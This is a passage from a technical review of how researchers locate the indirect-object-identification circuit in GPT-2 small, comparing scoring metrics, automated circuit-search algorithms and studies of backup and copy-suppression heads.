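Comparing a circuit with the full model favors keeping the negative heads only if the comparison is strict enough. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test compares only average logit differences, so their 13-head circuit could score well without any negative heads. This is much harder with KL divergence, the usual score in Conmy and colleagues' ACDC search, because it covers every token in the vocabulary and is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out.

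Li and Janson also give a practical reason for matching the model, which is that it requires fewer examples. Ordinary text has only one next token for each passage, while the model gives a probability for every possible token. This advantage is smaller for IOI, where researchers write the prompts and know the intended answer.

Their illustration of the difference can also be used to argue for the other side. They imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes individual predictions but makes them no better or worse on average. A circuit without the noise explains how the model does the task, but it doesn't match the model's predictions. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small finds the right name might reasonably prefer that circuit. It is less clear whether the negative name movers should be left out too, because unlike pure noise, they respond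 to the names in the sentence and have a consistent effect on the answer.

### The case for logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for locating heads, consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative, and advise against probability. They give the example of a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names. This head is important for predicting "Mary", but it doesn't help the model choose "Mary" over "John", so they think it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit. Logit difference excludes it. The choice of metric matters here only if the intervention changes the head's output, and a name swap might not, because the correct next word is still a name in both versions of the prompt.

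Logit difference also has a mathematical advantage. Apart from the final layer norm, it is a linear function of the residual stream at END:

$$\ell_{IO} - \ell_S = (w_{IO} - w_S) \cdot x,$$

where $x$ is the final state of the stream and $w_{IO}$ and $w_S$ are the vectors that convert it into the two logits. Because $x$ is a sum of component outputs, researchers can divide the logit difference into a direct contribution from each head. They can't divide a probability or a KL divergence this way, since the effect of each head depends on what the others have already added.

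Logit difference isn't always better at finding harmful heads, though. When Zhang and Nanda ran the same kind of search on the Greater-Than task, replacing the year's last two digits, only KL divergence revealed head 10.7 as harmful. The argument about name-boosting heads also assumes that predicting a name at all isn't part of the task. KL divergence is the better choice for explaining the model's complete next-word prediction.

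### Is GPT-2 small right 99% or 80% of the time?

Reported success rates for GPT-2 small on IOI also seem to conflict, largely because studies differ on what belongs to the task. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% in 2022, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found 79.7%, or 239 correct answers on 300 prompts.

The two studies count success differently. The 2022 paper's 99.3% is pairwise accuracy, which another table in that paper confirms: the S name has the higher logit on 0.7% of prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue each prompt with its most probable tokens and count a success only if the first word is the IO name. An answer of "the" or "them" is therefore a failure in the 2026 study, but it would count as a success in the 2022 study if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within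 the range reported in the 2022 study, but the main text of the 2022 paper gives no range for ordinary IOI prompts.

The prompts differ too. The 2026 audit used 29 names, four sentence forms and eight objects, and one of the objects accounts for most of the failures:

| Object in the sentence | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| the other seven objects | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

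Without "the keys", the success rate would be 92.5%. The effect also appeared when Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts. Over five random samples, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the word "keys" activated a feature for cryptographic keys, which interfered with the choice of name. But when they removed that feature from the residual stream at layer 8, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simpler explanation is that "the keys to the" is a common phrase, so the model may continue with "the" while still preferring the right name to the wrong one. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't list the wrong answers.

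Comparing the two names' logits on the same 300 prompts would show how many of the 61 failures were failures to tell the two people apart. This would also affect which heads matter on those prompts. If most of the wrong answers are words like "the", a head that makes names in general more likely could turn some failures into successes without changing the logit difference.

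## Which heads automated searches return

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, deciding after each round which heads to follow next. Automated searches instead apply a fixed rule to every component or edge. Some remove edges one at a time, some estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, and some learn a mask that determines which parts to keep. The rule makes a search repeatable, but the heads it returns still depend on the replacement value, score and cut-off that researchers choose.

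### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ. At each component, it tests incoming edges from later layers first, and from higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Users can change this order, which affected the results on another task where a small model continues repeated sequences.

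The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the circuit's KL divergence from the full model, but it doesn't limit the total, which can grow large over many removals. With τ = 0.0575, the value behind the paper's main IOI result, eight removals that each add 0.055 would bring the divergence to 0.44, the same value Conmy and colleagues measured for the published circuit.

ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model again for each edge it tests.

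### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating all the effects together:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and store every component's output.
2. Do the same on the corrupted version of the prompt.
3. Compute the gradient of the score on the IOI prompt, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each component's input.
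4. For each edge, multiply the difference between the two stored outputs by the gradient at the receiving component.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges, up to a chosen number.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the estimate for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v},$$

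where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $F$ is the score.

The estimate is accurate only if the score changes in a straight line between the two outputs. Suppose a component's output is a single number, which is 3 on the IOI prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The score rises one for one with this number up to 1, then stays flat. Replacing the 3 with 0 would lower the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of 3 × 0 = 0, and a search based on EAP would drop the edge.

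The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and original inputs:

$$s_{\text{IG}} = \frac{1}{m}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m)^\top (x_u - x'_u),$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of $F$ at the point $k/m$ of the way from the corrupted input of $v$ to the original one.

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first third of the straight line between the two inputs and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3. The estimate becomes 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Another variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that follows the model's gradients.

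Using gradients also restricts the choice of metric. KL divergence from the full model is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been replaced, so its gradient there is also zero. Plain EAP would therefore score every edge zero. Logit difference doesn't have this problem.

### Learning which parts to keep

The third approach adjusts all the components at the same time. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison with ACDC, gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. A component with a value of 1 keeps its output on the IOI prompt, one with a value of 0 gets its output on the corrupted prompt, and one with a value in between gets a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to keep the KL divergence low, with a penalty for keeping components. The algorithm then rounds every value to 0 or 1, and the size of the penalty determines how many components stay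 in the circuit.

Edge pruning and uniform gradient sampling learn a mask value for each edge. Li and Janson developed uniform gradient sampling for their comparison of replacement values in circuits. One IOI circuit they found with it has 385 edges, about 1.2% of the total, but they don't list the heads that these edges connect.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use random noise as the replacement value. Their method gives head $i$ the output

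$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the head's real output, $\lambda_i$ is its learned weight, and $\epsilon_i$ is noise with the same mean and variance as the head's outputs over a batch of prompts. Training lowers the KL divergence from the full model while penalising the information that gets through. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

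$$-\log(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 - 1}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2 (h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For an output one standard deviation from its mean, this penalty is 2.21 when λ is 0.9 and 0.015 when λ is 0.1. A head therefore keeps a high weight only if the predictions get worse without it. The paper's formula for all heads together takes the logarithm of a negative sum, which is presumably a misprint. IBCircuit then keeps the $k$ heads or edges with the highest weights.

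The noise that Bian and colleagues use helps define the task just as corrupted prompts would, although they present not having to design such prompts as an advantage. If a head produces the same output on every IOI prompt, its variance is zero and the noise is identical to its real output, so replacing it has no effect. The search could therefore leave out a head that only signaled that some name had appeared twice, as could a search that replaced outputs with their average over IOI prompts. Bian and colleagues search with noise but test the finished circuits with replacement outputs from prompts that contain other names.

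| Method | Replacement value in the search | Score | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | output on the corrupted prompt | KL divergence | threshold τ for each edge |
| EAP | same, with the effect estimated from one gradient | usually logit difference | chosen number of edges |
| EAP-IG | same, with the gradient averaged over several points | usually logit difference | chosen number of edges |
| Subnetwork probing | mixture of the original and corrupted outputs | KL divergence plus a size penalty | mask rounded to 0 or 1 |
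| IBCircuit | mixture of the original output and noise | KL divergence plus an information penalty | chosen number of heads or edges |

### The heads ACDC found

With τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the published circuit, and left out the other 17. The chance that nine heads picked at random from the model's 144 would all be in the published circuit is about 1 in 18 million.

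Conmy and colleagues ran this search on 50 prompts from a single template and took the replacement values from three-name prompts. To save time, they did not separate each head's query, key and value inputs, which reduced the graph from about 32,500 edges to about 11,600. The run took eight minutes.

The text doesn't list the nine heads by number, and its two descriptions of their classes contradict each other. One passage in the appendix says they include previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. The next says the circuit contains no previous-token heads and no negative name movers. The second description is more plausible. In the published account, previous-token heads affect S-inhibition heads through induction heads, so a circuit with previous-token and S-inhibition heads but no induction heads would be missing a step. "Previous-token heads" in the first passage may be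 a mistake for "induction heads".

At a much lower threshold, τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. The circuit now included previous-token heads and both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, as well as some heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. No threshold that Conmy and colleagues report gives exactly the 26 heads of the published circuit. The two runs also seem to differ in more than the threshold, because the 443 edges come from the larger graph with separate queries, keys and values. An edge that carries all three inputs together tends to have a larger effect than an edge that carries only one, so it is more likely to exceed a given threshold.

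When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with logit difference, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. This follows almost directly from ACDC's rule, which under logit difference removes an edge unless doing so lowers the score by at least τ. Removing a head that works against the right answer normally raises the score, so ACDC removes its edges however small τ is. With KL divergence, the same removal counts as damage because it moves the predictions away from the full model's, but the damage was evidently too small to exceed the higher threshold.

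A search that optimizes only for a higher logit difference can also overshoot the full model's value. Some of the resulting IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for GPT-2 small on these prompts, so they don't describe the model's behavior well.

An obvious fix is to aim for the full model's logit difference instead of the highest one. Conmy and colleagues tried a rule that removes an edge if

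$$|F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(G)| - |F(H) - F(G)| < \tau,$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the edge. Suppose that the full model's logit difference is 3.55 and that removing a certain edge lowers the circuit's by 0.5. If the circuit is at 4.5, the removal brings it closer to the target, so the edge goes. If the circuit is at 3.0, the same removal takes it further away, and the edge stays as long as τ is below 0.5. Whether a head makes the list can then depend on when the search reaches it. In an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during one run.

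They also tried removing an edge only if it changed the score by less than τ in either direction. This rule should favor the negative heads, since a large increase now counts as much as a large decrease. But its IOI circuits matched the published one less closely than those found with ordinary logit difference.

### Six algorithms on the same prompts

Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT, a software library that contains several of these algorithms. They ran six of them on GPT-2 small with the same 256 IOI prompts and compared each algorithm's 15 top-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. One of the six, CD-T, splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model, without using gradients or ablation.

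The whole numbers in the second column below correspond to the paper's overlap scores. The next two columns show how much of the full model's behaviour each circuit preserved with the other components set to their values from the corrupted prompts or to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit matched the full model's logit difference.

| Algorithm | Published heads found, out of 15 | Score with corrupted outputs | Score with zeros | Time in seconds |
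|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 | 140 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 25 |

Fifteen components drawn at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include one or two of the 15 heads on average. The three versions of EAP did much better, returning mostly name movers and S-inhibition heads, along with the first MLP. IBCircuit was also clearly above chance, while ACDC was not.

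ACDC's result is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, in which all nine heads were correct. Seth and colleagues attribute the result to the conversion of ACDC's output. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size depends on the threshold, but their comparison needs a ranking of components. The score may also have contributed. They used logit difference and describe ACDC as removing an edge when the score stays within a tolerance of the full model's, which resembles the rule Conmy and colleagues found unstable.

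The 15-head answer key also makes ACDC look worse than it should. According to Seth and colleagues, ACDC's top 15 included every head in layer 10, and six of that layer's heads are in the published circuit. Since ACDC got credit for only two heads, the key must leave out at least four of those six. Scored against the full published list, the same output would have had at least six correct heads instead of two. That still wouldn't be a good result, because selecting an entire layer does little to locate particular heads.

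Seth and colleagues don't name the negative name movers among the classes in their key. The other classes contain 24 published heads, so the key must also omit nine of those. An algorithm that returned these nine would get no credit for them.

CD-T's top 15 components were 12 MLPs and three heads that are not among the 15 published heads in the key. Seth and colleagues conclude that CD-T found a faithful circuit with no heads in common with the established one. But the faithfulness scores seem to come from a much larger circuit than the 15 components used to count overlap. The sparsity setting was 0.3, which kept about 70% of the components in their experiment on another model. The same share of GPT-2 small would be about 109 of its 156 components. If CD-T had put the published heads at ranks 16 to 30, they would all have been in the circuit that scored 0.894 and 1.000. The experiment shows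 that CD-T ranks components very differently from EAP, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small can do IOI without the published heads.

CD-T's tendency to return MLPs may not be an error either. The published list leaves out MLPs by design, so an MLP that a method finds can't count as a match. Ranking the attention heads separately would show whether the heads CD-T ranks highest also differ from those on the list.

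IBCircuit's result in CircuitKIT differs from the one in its original paper. Bian and colleagues ranked only attention heads and found that IBCircuit agreed with the published circuit better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient method did. They compared lists in steps of a tenth of the heads (about 14) and didn't name the heads on each list. CircuitKIT ranks the heads together with 12 MLPs for 15 places, which could account for part of the difference.

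### The published circuit as an answer key

The 2022 study did not provide a complete list of the circuit's edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to construct one to compare with search results. Where the published diagram connects two classes of heads, they connected every head in one class to every head in the other. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. The resulting list has 1,041 edges, many of which Wang and colleagues never tested individually. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that it probably includes unnecessary edges and omits important ones.

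Conmy and colleagues measured agreement with this key by the area under a curve (AUC), which combines the results from many thresholds. The curve plots the share of the key's edges a search finds against the share of other edges it includes by mistake. A perfect search scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. A search can score below 0.5 without doing worse than guessing, because they filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically.

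| Replacement value | Score used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| output on a three-name prompt | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 |
| output on a three-name prompt | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 |
| zeros | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 |
| zeros | logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 |

The settings made a larger difference than the algorithm. With KL divergence and three-name prompts, ACDC did better than subnetwork probing, but it did worse when logit difference replaced KL divergence. HISP, which ranks components by a gradient estimate similar to EAP's, did better than both with logit difference, scoring 0.836.

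The same study found the opposite pattern on two tiny transformers compiled from code, so zeros are not simply a poor replacement value. One transformer, described in the first section, computes the share of characters that are an "x", and the other reverses a list. Their known circuits have only 10 and 15 edges.

| Model | ACDC with corrupted outputs | ACDC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small on IOI (KL divergence) | 0.869 | 0.539 |
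| compiled model, share of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| compiled model, list reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 |

In each case, ACDC did best with the replacement value that suited the reference circuit. Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit with three-name prompts, so it contains what the model needs to tell two names apart. The reference circuits for the compiled models also include edges that carry constant information, such as token positions, which a search can detect with zeros but not with values from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues had noticed part of this problem and, as they describe in an appendix, randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC recovered none of the components that depend on position alone.

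After Miller and colleagues corrected this mismatch on the first of these models, all three search algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

Nobody can make the same correction for GPT-2 small, because its training did not follow a known program. A low AUC on IOI could mean that the search failed, that its settings define a different task, or that the reference circuit is wrong. Zero ablation probably does define a different task, since the circuit must then also include the components that make the model predict a name as the next word.

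The list of 26 heads has also been public since 2022. Researchers can adjust a new algorithm until its output resembles the list, and a language-model agent asked to find the circuit might repeat the list from its training data. A close match is therefore better evidence that a method works if its developers fixed its settings beforehand on another task.

### Scoring a search without the key

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares searches by how well their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. For IOI, it also has a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A method that returned the published heads would score well on that set only if those heads reproduced the model's behaviour on the new prompts.

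They point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for both of the aims described in the previous section, doing the task well and matching the full model. MIB scores these separately. If $f(k)$ is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers with a fraction $k$ of the edges, measured from the score with everything ablated, then the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \quad \text{and} \quad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

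A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is zero. Suppose a search leaves out the negative name movers and its circuit reaches $f = 1.14$. The extra 0.14 improves the CPR but makes the CMD worse. A method can therefore rank first on CPR because it leaves out the negative name movers, even though including them would improve its CMD.

Across four tasks and several models, attribution methods such as EAP and methods that learn masks did best at locating circuits. This fits the result for EAP in CircuitKIT, but it is weak evidence about which method would give the best short list of heads, because both scores cover circuits of every size, up to the complete model. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the total area, and those with less than 1% account for a hundredth of it. For GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, close to the 385 edges in the circuit from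 uniform gradient sampling.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a separate model to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they can check directly whether a search method finds the correct edges. A method that works on this model could still struggle with GPT-2 small, where several heads can substitute for one another.

### Missed heads and unnecessary heads

A search can leave out a published head because the algorithm missed it or because the circuit doesn't need it under the chosen settings. To find out which, a researcher can keep the prompts, replacement value, score and circuit size fixed and look for a better-scoring circuit that includes the head. If one exists, the search missed the head. Otherwise, leaving it out was correct under those settings, and the published list includes it because that list was made using different criteria.

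By this standard, ACDC correctly left out the negative name movers when it used logit difference. These heads lower logit difference, which the search was meant to keep high, so a better algorithm with the same settings should leave them out too. With KL divergence, their absence at τ = 0.0575 was due to the threshold, since ACDC recovered them at a lower one with the same metric. The previous-token heads also appeared only at the lower threshold, if the second description of the nine-head circuit is the right one.

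Search algorithms also miss useful edges. Bian and colleagues compared IOI circuits with equal numbers of edges, testing them all with the same replacement values. As the circuits got smaller, those from IBCircuit consistently had a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than those from ACDC and EAP. ACDC and EAP must therefore have left out some edges that would have improved their circuits on that test. The comparison doesn't identify these edges, so they could belong to heads already on the list.

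The same distinction applies to heads that a search adds. In 2022, Wang and colleagues looked only for heads that changed the difference between the two names' logits, while ACDC was set up to preserve the model's predictions for every possible next token. ACDC could therefore keep a head that made "the" less likely at the end of the sentence, even if the earlier search missed it. This may be true of 9.2 and 11.11, which Conmy and colleagues treat as extraneous because the 2022 study did not find them. A simple first check would be to ablate both heads in the full model and measure the KL divergence and the logit difference. If the KL divergence rose and the logit difference stayed the same, the heads would be part of how GPT-2 small predicts the next word without affecting its choice between Mary and John.

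## Backup and negative heads

Ten of the 26 heads in the published circuit depend more visibly than the rest on how the experiment is done. Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers only after ablating the three name movers. Any search that simply maximizes logit difference leaves out the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Both groups help explain why the model still performs so well without its name movers, since the backup heads replace them and the negative heads stop suppressing the right answer.

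### How the backup heads got onto the list

Wang and colleagues noticed that each type of head in the circuit seemed to have several copies. To check that they hadn't missed any, they ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which would take it from 3.56 to about 3.38. When they repeated the first round of path patching on the ablated model, heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

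Some of the heads that now helped were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection hardly changes the circuit's behaviour. Almost a third of the published list therefore depends on this cut-off.

The eight heads also behave quite differently from one another while the name movers are still working:

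| Heads | Where they attend from END | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mostly to IO, like the name movers | the name they attend to |
| 10.2, 11.9 | equally to IO and S1 | both names |
| 11.2 | more to S1 | mostly the subject's name |
| 9.7 | to S2 | unclear |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying S2, while its appendix describes it as writing "negatively". These descriptions agree if "negatively" means that the head lowers the logit difference, but contradict each other if it means that the head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Either way, only four of the eight backup heads resemble name movers in the intact model, and 11.2 seems to favour the wrong name.

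Heads 9.0 and 9.7 met the selection rule, but their outputs can't change when the name movers are ablated. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so 9.0 and 9.7 receive the same input whether or not 9.6 and 9.9 are ablated, and head 10.0 is in a later layer. Later MLPs and the final layer norm may process the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 differently, but the two heads can't be replacing the name movers in the way that "backup" suggests.

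### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is to suppress words that the model is about to repeat:

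1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict if that word already appears in the text. This improves the model's predictions on ordinary text on average, but in IOI the right answer is a name already in the prompt. The name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

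To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the logits with a version that could do little except suppress copies. They kept the head's real output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the head's direct contribution:

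$$1 - \frac{KL_{\text{suppression only}}}{KL_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The 76.9% figure depends on how the effect is scored. The restricted head preserved 82% of the effect when McDougall and colleagues measured the average change in prediction loss, but only 45% when they measured the absolute change on each token. The restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less unusual than it may seem, although 10.7 did score highest. The head's weights provide more specific evidence. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

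For IOI, McDougall and colleagues also checked whether the name movers control where the negative heads attend. They replaced the input that the negative heads get from the name movers with an activation from a three-name prompt. The negative heads then attended almost equally to IO and S1, with attention weights differing by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Ablating the name movers therefore removes the input that makes the negative heads attend more to IO than to S1.

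This explains why the negative heads do less harm after the ablation, but not why head 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference to raising it in the 2022 experiment. Equal attention to IO and S1 should bring the head's effect close to zero without changing its sign. The sign may have changed because the subject appears twice in the sentence, so a head that suppressed names more or less evenly could lower the subject's logit more than the indirect object's. McDougall and colleagues did not test this.

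### How much of the repair comes from suppression

To divide up the self-repair on IOI, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers. If $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the contributions of head $c$ before and after, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. The paper is inconsistent about whether this experiment ablated all three name movers or only the two in layer 9, so the figure is hard to compare exactly with the 2022 result.

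The other 61% must come from elsewhere, including the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues combined the name movers' output matrices with the query and key matrices of later heads, and compared the results for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Ablating the name mover makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy the name, and makes the negative heads suppress it less. Both changes raise the logit difference.

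When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit, most backup heads hardly responded. Some information in that output other than the direct boost to "Mary" must therefore suppress these heads, but the study did not identify it.

### Other explanations for self-repair

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, can't fully explain self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected it was the cause, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, a set of open research models that McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout.

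Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of IOI. They defined it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. By this measure, the model partly compensated for the loss of many late heads, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

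Part of the repair comes from the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head whose only effect on the logits is direct, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

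where $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. The first term is the repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they capped the percentages to get a usable average and advise against treating the figure as precise.

The layer norm probably matters less for IOI when the score is logit difference, because it rescales both names' logits together. If $S/S'$ were 1.02, the first term would add only 0.02 × 3.56 = 0.07 to the logit difference. Ablating three heads at once could change the scale more than that, but rescaling can't change the sign of a head's contribution, and 10.7's went from harmful to helpful.

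Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works on the same principle. A few neurons often accounted for much of the cancellation, but they differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined. If such neurons contribute to the repair on IOI, a list of attention heads leaves them out.

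Their more speculative proposal is that each layer refines a provisional answer in the residual stream. If no head has moved the name yet, the signal that it needs moving is still in the stream, and a later head can act on it. In support of this, the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of repair for induction heads or previous-token heads, so the proposal can't describe the whole model.

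### Do backup heads switch on, or were they responding all along?

Ablation compares only two states, with and without the name movers, so it can't distinguish a head that switches on when they are ablated from one that always adjusts in proportion to what they write. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tried to tell these apart by altering heads 9.6 and 9.9 gradually.

They used 300 pairs of IOI prompts that were identical except that the two names traded places. If $a$ is a name mover's output on one prompt and $a'$ its output on the other, they replaced $a$ with

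$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a'.$$

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the output is halfway between the two prompts and favours neither name, and at λ = −1 it is the output from the other prompt. At each strength, they measured a later head's contribution as the drop in the logit difference when they replaced that head's output with its output on the partner prompt in the unaltered model. A head that switched on after damage would have a flat response followed by a jump. A head that always responded in proportion would follow a straight line,

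$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $b$ is its contribution at the midpoint. A negative slope γ means that the head helps more as the name movers help less. Ten heads of the 2022 circuit, as Ahmad and colleagues list it, come late enough to respond:

| Head | Class in the published circuit | Slope γ | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
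| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | not in the circuit | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | no |

Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup name mover, but it is not among the eight on the 2022 list. Its slope is larger than those of four heads on that list.

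The classes look much less distinct here than in the published circuit. Head 10.7 responds far more strongly than any backup head, and the slopes of the six backup heads in the table sum to only 0.26. Head 10.0, a name mover, behaves like a mild backup for the other two. The backup heads that most resemble name movers in the intact model, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, hardly respond, and 9.0 can't respond. These heads may be weak name movers that stand out once the strong ones are removed.

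Head 10.7's dominance is compatible with the 39% figure from *Copy Suppression*. The earlier experiment counted only each head's direct effect on the logits, while the slopes also include effects that pass through later heads. The interventions on the name movers also differed.

The results for the weakest heads depend on details of the analysis. When Ahmad and colleagues instead took the replacement outputs from partner runs with the name movers altered to the same degree, all ten heads passed their test. When they left out the measurements at λ = 1, two of the ten no longer passed and 8.10 did, although 8.10 comes before the name movers, so altering them can't affect it. The lines predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and λ = −½ well, but these points lie between the ones used for fitting, so other smooth curves could fit too, though a sudden switch is unlikely.

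Head 11.10 initially had a curved response, and Ahmad and colleagues traced the curvature to 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. (The starting slope here differs from the −0.035 in the table.) This fits an earlier result from McDougall and colleagues that 11.10 backs up 10.7. If 10.7 has already suppressed a name, there is less left for 11.10 to suppress.

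### How much the replacement value matters

If the linear relationship holds, the amount of compensation depends directly on the replacement value. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 0 raises the contribution of head 10.7 by 0.89, and moving from λ = 1 to λ = −1 raises it by 1.77. The damage to the name movers' own contribution also roughly doubles, so later heads should offset about the same share of it.

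A fixed cut-off could still produce different lists. The contribution of head 11.6 would rise by 0.06 at λ = 0 and by 0.12 at λ = −1. If the list included only heads whose contribution rose by at least 0.07, which is 2% of the full model's logit difference, it would include 11.6 at λ = −1 but not at λ = 0. This is only an illustration, because the 2022 rule was based on each head's direct effect after the ablation, not on the rise in its contribution.

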